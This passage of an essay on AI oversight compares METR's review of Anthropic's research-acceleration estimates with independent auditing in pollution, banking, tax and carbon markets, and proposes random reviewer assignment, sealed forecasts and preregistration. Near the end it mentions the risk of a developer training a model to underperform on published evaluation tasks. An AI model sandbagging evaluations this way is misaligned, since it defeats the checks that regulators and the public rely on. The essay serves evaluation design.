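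A second team would also help with METR's conflicts of interest. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A reviewer from another organisation would have less reason to protect METR's relationship with Anthropic, though that organisation might soon have a similar relationship of its own.

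The forecast behind the November 10 announcement is easier to check than anything METR estimated, because within a year or so Anthropic will know how fast it progressed. Nobody will ever observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. Anthropic could give METR and a second reviewer a dated copy of the forecast now to compare with the results later. That would show whether Anthropic predicts its own pace well, even if AI's contribution to that pace remains a matter of judgement.

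## Do fixed rules and independent auditors work better?

Anthropic chose METR, controlled what METR could publish about its evidence, and decided whether it had crossed its own threshold. Other fields have tried stricter arrangements. Researchers tested one of them in a randomised trial in India.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Until 2015, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors often charged less than the pollution readings cost to take, which suggests that some never took them.

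*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants normally paid about 24,000. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

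Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard in 29% of readings. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

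Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee, and without random assignment, auditors could still win work through a reputation for leniency.

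Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator still had not introduced the on-site rechecks four years later, and two other states that considered the reforms kept their old rules. We can't tell from the trial whether random assignment and fixed fees work without the rechecks.

Italy offers some evidence on random assignment alone. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt after the country began assigning their auditors at random. The effect was largest where mayors had been most likely to have captured their auditors. It also grew with the auditor's expertise, so random assignment may involve a trade-off if the new auditor is more independent but knows less.

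### What AI reviews lack

| Feature of the Gujarat trial | METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | No, Anthropic chose METR |
| Fee from a central pool | No, though donors rather than Anthropic fund METR |
| Rechecks by another team | No |
| Pay for accuracy | No |

Paying reviewers for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure almost the same thing, but a second team at Anthropic could only produce another estimate. If reviewers were paid more for agreeing with each other, each would try to guess the other's answer, and the developer's published figure would be the obvious guess.

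Testing reviewers on problems with known answers would be better. A statistician could simulate a company's release dates, usage logs and benchmark scores with a chosen AI effect built in, then pay reviewers according to how closely they estimate its size. This would expose careless or biased methods. But a reviewer who does well on simulated companies could still misjudge the effect at a real one, because the simulation contains only the complications the statistician thought of.

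### A second team chosen by lot

In an AI version of the Gujarat system, a public body could keep a list of qualified teams, collect a compulsory fee from every frontier developer, and assign a team at random to each major risk report. The team would make its own estimate of uplift or research acceleration before reading the developer's, and the developer would have to publish both.

METR's investigation took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Two such assessments a year at each of five developers would take roughly five person-years, which the companies could easily afford. Expertise and trust are scarcer, because few organisations could do this work and every new team that sees a developer's secrets could leak them. It would therefore be better to draw auditors from three strong teams than from twenty weak ones.

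The developer can get around this most easily by controlling the evidence. If both teams read the same selected documents and interview the same well-prepared employees, they will probably agree, and readers will take their agreement as confirmation. To prevent this, the teams should choose their own interviewees and draw their own samples from the logs.

### How banks came to measure their own risk

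Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Regulators used to sort loans into broad categories and set one capital requirement for each, so a loan to a safe company could require as much capital as a loan to a risky one. In 2007, Basel II, a new set of rules written by an international committee of bank supervisors, let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks had more than a hundred of them, with thousands of parameters.

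Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the results by comparing different banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so one bank's estimate could affect its capital requirement while another's did not. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement, enough to cut it by 12.5% to 17.5% for a typical loan.

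The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have recognised the risk when setting prices. The bias was worse at banks that were short of capital and where the rules left more of the calculation to the bank. Behn and colleagues calculated that capital requirements for loans under the new system would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if they had reflected actual defaults.

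Banks could produce estimates that were too low without anyone falsifying a number. They did not significantly lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system. The problem was worst among loans made after the reform, as we would expect if the models had become less reliable once the new system rewarded low estimates. An AI developer's tests could become less reliable in the same way, even if every employee were sincere.

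A developer could run a similar comparison on itself. It could survey a random half of its research staff about AI's effect on their work for the risk report, and ask the other half the same questions for planning computing needs. A large gap between the two sets of answers would be strong evidence that the survey's purpose had biased them. The comparison would take little effort, but staff who talked to each other could easily work out what the company was doing.

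### Comparing forecasts with losses

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading. The usual measure, value-at-risk, is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors check it by backtesting, which means comparing forecasts with outcomes. They count the days on which losses exceeded the bank's figure, called exceptions, and adjust the capital requirement:

$$\text{capital} = k \times \text{value-at-risk}, \qquad 3 \le k \le 4$$

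The multiplier $k$ is 3 for a bank with up to four exceptions in a year and reaches 4 at ten exceptions.

Even with daily data, this test is fairly weak. A bank with accurate estimates would average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, but if the days are independent, it has an 11% chance of five or more. A bank whose losses exceed its figure twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of four or fewer exceptions.

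*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter (days when losses exceeded the bank's own forecast), close to the 0.63 expected from accurate forecasts. But they had very few exceptions before the financial crisis and 1.52 per quarter from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, so the forecasts were least reliable when banks had the most to gain from reporting low risk.

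The penalty was also flawed. Banks just over the limit of four exceptions had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it, probably because they had already borne much of the burden of extra scrutiny. Backtesting gave researchers the data to detect the bias, but it did not stop banks from holding less capital now at the risk of a penalty later.

### What an AI developer could backtest

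Nobody can backtest a counterfactual, because only one of the two outcomes happens. But a developer also forecasts how capable its models will become, and those forecasts can be checked against results. Before training a new model, it could give a reviewer sealed ranges for 20 results, such as benchmark scores and the share of research tasks the model completes unaided. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the result, an accurate forecaster misses about two and has only a 4% chance of missing five or more. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so misses may occur together, and the reviewer should look at several releases before drawing conclusions. Results that mostly missed by landing above their ranges would be especially worrying, because the developer would be underestimating its own models.

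The obvious trick is to give ranges so wide that they can't fail. A standard scoring rule penalises this. For a range from $l$ to $u$:

$$\text{penalty} = (u - l) + 20 \times \text{distance of the result outside the range}$$

If the result is 62, a range of 55 to 65 gets a penalty of 10, a range of 50 to 60 gets 50, and a range of 30 to 90 gets 60. A developer gets the lowest penalty on average by giving the range it really believes.

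This would take little effort, although the forecasts would reveal the developer's plans to the reviewer. A developer trying to get around it would more likely forecast capabilities honestly and bias only its estimate of how much of the progress is due to AI, because no later result can contradict that estimate.

### A limit on how much a model can save

By 2017, the Basel committee had found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks weighted their risks. It responded with an output floor, which limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. Regulators multiply each loan by a weight for its risk and add up the results to get risk-weighted assets. Let $M$ be the total from the bank's models and $S$ the total from standard weights that apply to every bank. With the full floor:

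$$\text{risk-weighted assets} = \max(M,\; 0.725 \times S)$$

A hypothetical bank has a standard total of €80 billion, a model total of €45 billion and a floor of €58 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, it needs €4.64 billion of capital instead of €3.6 billion, and lowering its model total further would not reduce that requirement.

The floor doesn't make the estimate accurate. A bank whose honest total is €70 billion can still report €58 billion and save almost €1 billion in capital, while a bank whose loans are very safe has to hold more than it should. Once the floor applies, the safe bank can't reduce its requirement by replacing a risky borrower with a safer one in the same standard category. The models were supposed to solve that problem.

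The EU began phasing in its output floor in 2025. The floor is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief after that. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reported that the full rules would raise banks' risk-weighted assets by 8% on average by 2033. Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, described a French push for relief, which Finnish and Dutch supervisors resisted. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, reported that one option, making the temporary relief permanent, would give banks the biggest cut by 2033.

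Britain's floor takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026). PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1* puts the floor at 72.5%, phased in through 2030. The authority had delayed its rules by a year, citing competitiveness and uncertainty about when other countries would act.

American regulators proposed a different approach in March 2026, under which large banks would calculate their capital once. Banks currently calculate it in two ways and use the higher result, as Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* explains. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes standard methods for credit risk, where a floor would have little effect, and a hybrid approach for market risk. The proposal rejects the output floor for market risk. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* says other countries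 may relax their own rules in response.

A senior French regulator argues that repairs to banks' models have already dealt with the variability (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). That may be true, since the German evidence ends in 2012. But the floor is most useful when supervisors wrongly believe they have fixed the models. The dispute shows that a fixed rule can come under pressure before it has fully taken effect. Regulators worry about losing business to other countries, much as AI developers worry about falling behind rivals.

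### A default that the developer has to disprove

British regulators set a more flexible floor for credit lines that banks can cancel at any time. Grant Thornton's *Pillar 2A Phase 1* explains that banks must treat 20% of certain unused retail credit lines as if customers had borrowed the money. A bank can use a lower figure if it has evidence to support it, but never one below 10%.

A regulator could treat AI's acceleration of research similarly. Once a developer's progress reached 1.5 times its old pace, the regulator would presume that AI had doubled the rate of research. The developer would have to take the precautions required for a doubling unless it could show with 95% confidence that the effect was smaller. Some basic precautions would apply regardless.

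The table compares this default with a rule that applies only when the developer's estimate reaches 2. The estimate's error is assumed to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| True effect of AI | Precautions apply if estimate is at least 2 | Precautions apply unless disproved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1% of the time | 25% |
| 1.6 times | 9% | 62% |
| 2.2 times | 75% | 99% |
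| 2.2 times, but developer shades its estimate down by 0.3 | 37% | 91% |

The default is much harder to defeat with a modest bias, but it produces many false alarms. A developer whose true effect is 1.6 would have to take unnecessary precautions 62% of the time. Cutting its measurement error to 0.1 would lower that false alarm rate to about 1%. The default would therefore reward better measurement, unlike Anthropic's current threshold.

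However, those calculations cover only random error. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a developer could disprove the default by choosing a method that produced a low estimate. If ten independent methods produced estimates with the same spread of 0.3 around a true effect of 2.2, the lowest would average about 1.74.

### Registering the baseline before the test

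Developers would have less room to choose if they had to register their method with an outsider before seeing any results. For an uplift trial, they would specify which tools the control group may use and how they will recruit participants and score their work. For research acceleration, they would specify which past models form the baseline and how they will combine the models' test scores.

But a registered method can become outdated, as Anthropic's preset tests did. A sensible compromise is to let the developer switch methods if it publishes the results of both. Readers could then see whether the new method gave the developer a more favorable result.

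A developer could run a private trial first and then register whichever baseline had produced the lowest uplift. To prevent this, developers should register each trial before anyone at the company can use the model, and an outsider with access to the company's logs could check the dates. A developer could also register five trials and publish only one, so the registry should list every trial publicly.

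### Fixed returns and formulas in tax

Governments can go further and set the baseline themselves. The OECD's Amount B does this for subsidiaries that buy goods from their own group and sell them wholesale. The group looks up a standard profit of 1.5% to 5.5% of sales, based on the subsidiary's industry and its use of assets and staff, instead of searching for comparables. In the earlier coffee-machine example, the subsidiary could defend any profit from $2 million to $6 million on sales of $100 million. A fixed return of 3% would set the profit at $3 million.

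Countries could start using Amount B in 2025, so it is too early to measure its effect on tax revenue. Amount B also excludes intangible property, the main subject of disputes like Facebook's, where the estimates were furthest apart. Companies will probably respond by giving subsidiaries slightly more or fewer functions, depending on whether the standard return suits them.

A formula can replace internal prices. American states and Canadian provinces divide a company's profit according to measures such as its sales and payroll in each place. Mintz and Smart (2004) compared Canadian companies that had to use the formula with similar ones that could shift income between separate subsidiaries. Taxable income was about twice as sensitive to provincial tax rates among the companies that could shift it, so the formula reduced the response to tax but did not eliminate it.

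Some of the remaining response involves real activity. Goolsbee and Maydew (2000) estimated that an American state could raise its manufacturing employment by about 1% by cutting payroll's weight in the formula from a third to a quarter. Moving a factory is more expensive than changing an internal price, so companies do it less, but it also distorts the economy more.

A formula for AI would use quantities that outsiders can count. For example, a law could require an external review whenever a company's AI agents work more than five hours for each hour its employees work. Anthropic would have passed that threshold by August 2026. The company wouldn't have to estimate anything, but the ratio would only loosely track research speed, since a developer that wasted its agents' time could pass the threshold before a more efficient one. Developers could also stay under the threshold by moving agents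 to a contractor or combining several agents into one, so the law would have to define "agent" and "hour of work" carefully.

### Carbon baselines set centrally

Under the method it published in 2023, Verra estimates deforestation across a whole region and divides it among forest projects using a map of deforestation risk. Previously, each project's developer chose a nearby area and extrapolated its deforestation. The change removes much of the discretion that West and colleagues criticised. But a developer can still look for land where the map overstates the risk, which is the same selection problem that California had.

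The crediting mechanism under the Paris Agreement requires baselines below business as usual and lowers them over time. In the hypothetical project described earlier, cutting the 100,000-tonne baseline by 10% would reduce the developer's credits from 35,000 to 25,000. That would still be 10,000 too many if the true baseline was 80,000 tonnes, but 29% fewer than the developer deserved if it was 100,000. Honest developers may therefore be the first to give up on the scheme. Neither system has existed long enough for researchers to compare many of its baselines with later emissions.

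A public body that ran the control group in AI uplift trials could make a similar cut to the group's success rate, to allow for AI help the group wasn't meant to have. In the earlier example, a contaminated control group succeeded 18% of the time and people with the model succeeded 36% of the time, for an uplift of 2. Lowering the control group's rate by a tenth raises the uplift to 2.2, still well short of the true 3.

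Such trials are expensive, and the public body would have to repeat them as the tasks became outdated. If it published the tasks, developers could train a model to do badly on them while leaving it just as helpful on similar ones. The body would therefore need to keep some tasks secret and run that part of the trial itself, with access to the model before its release.
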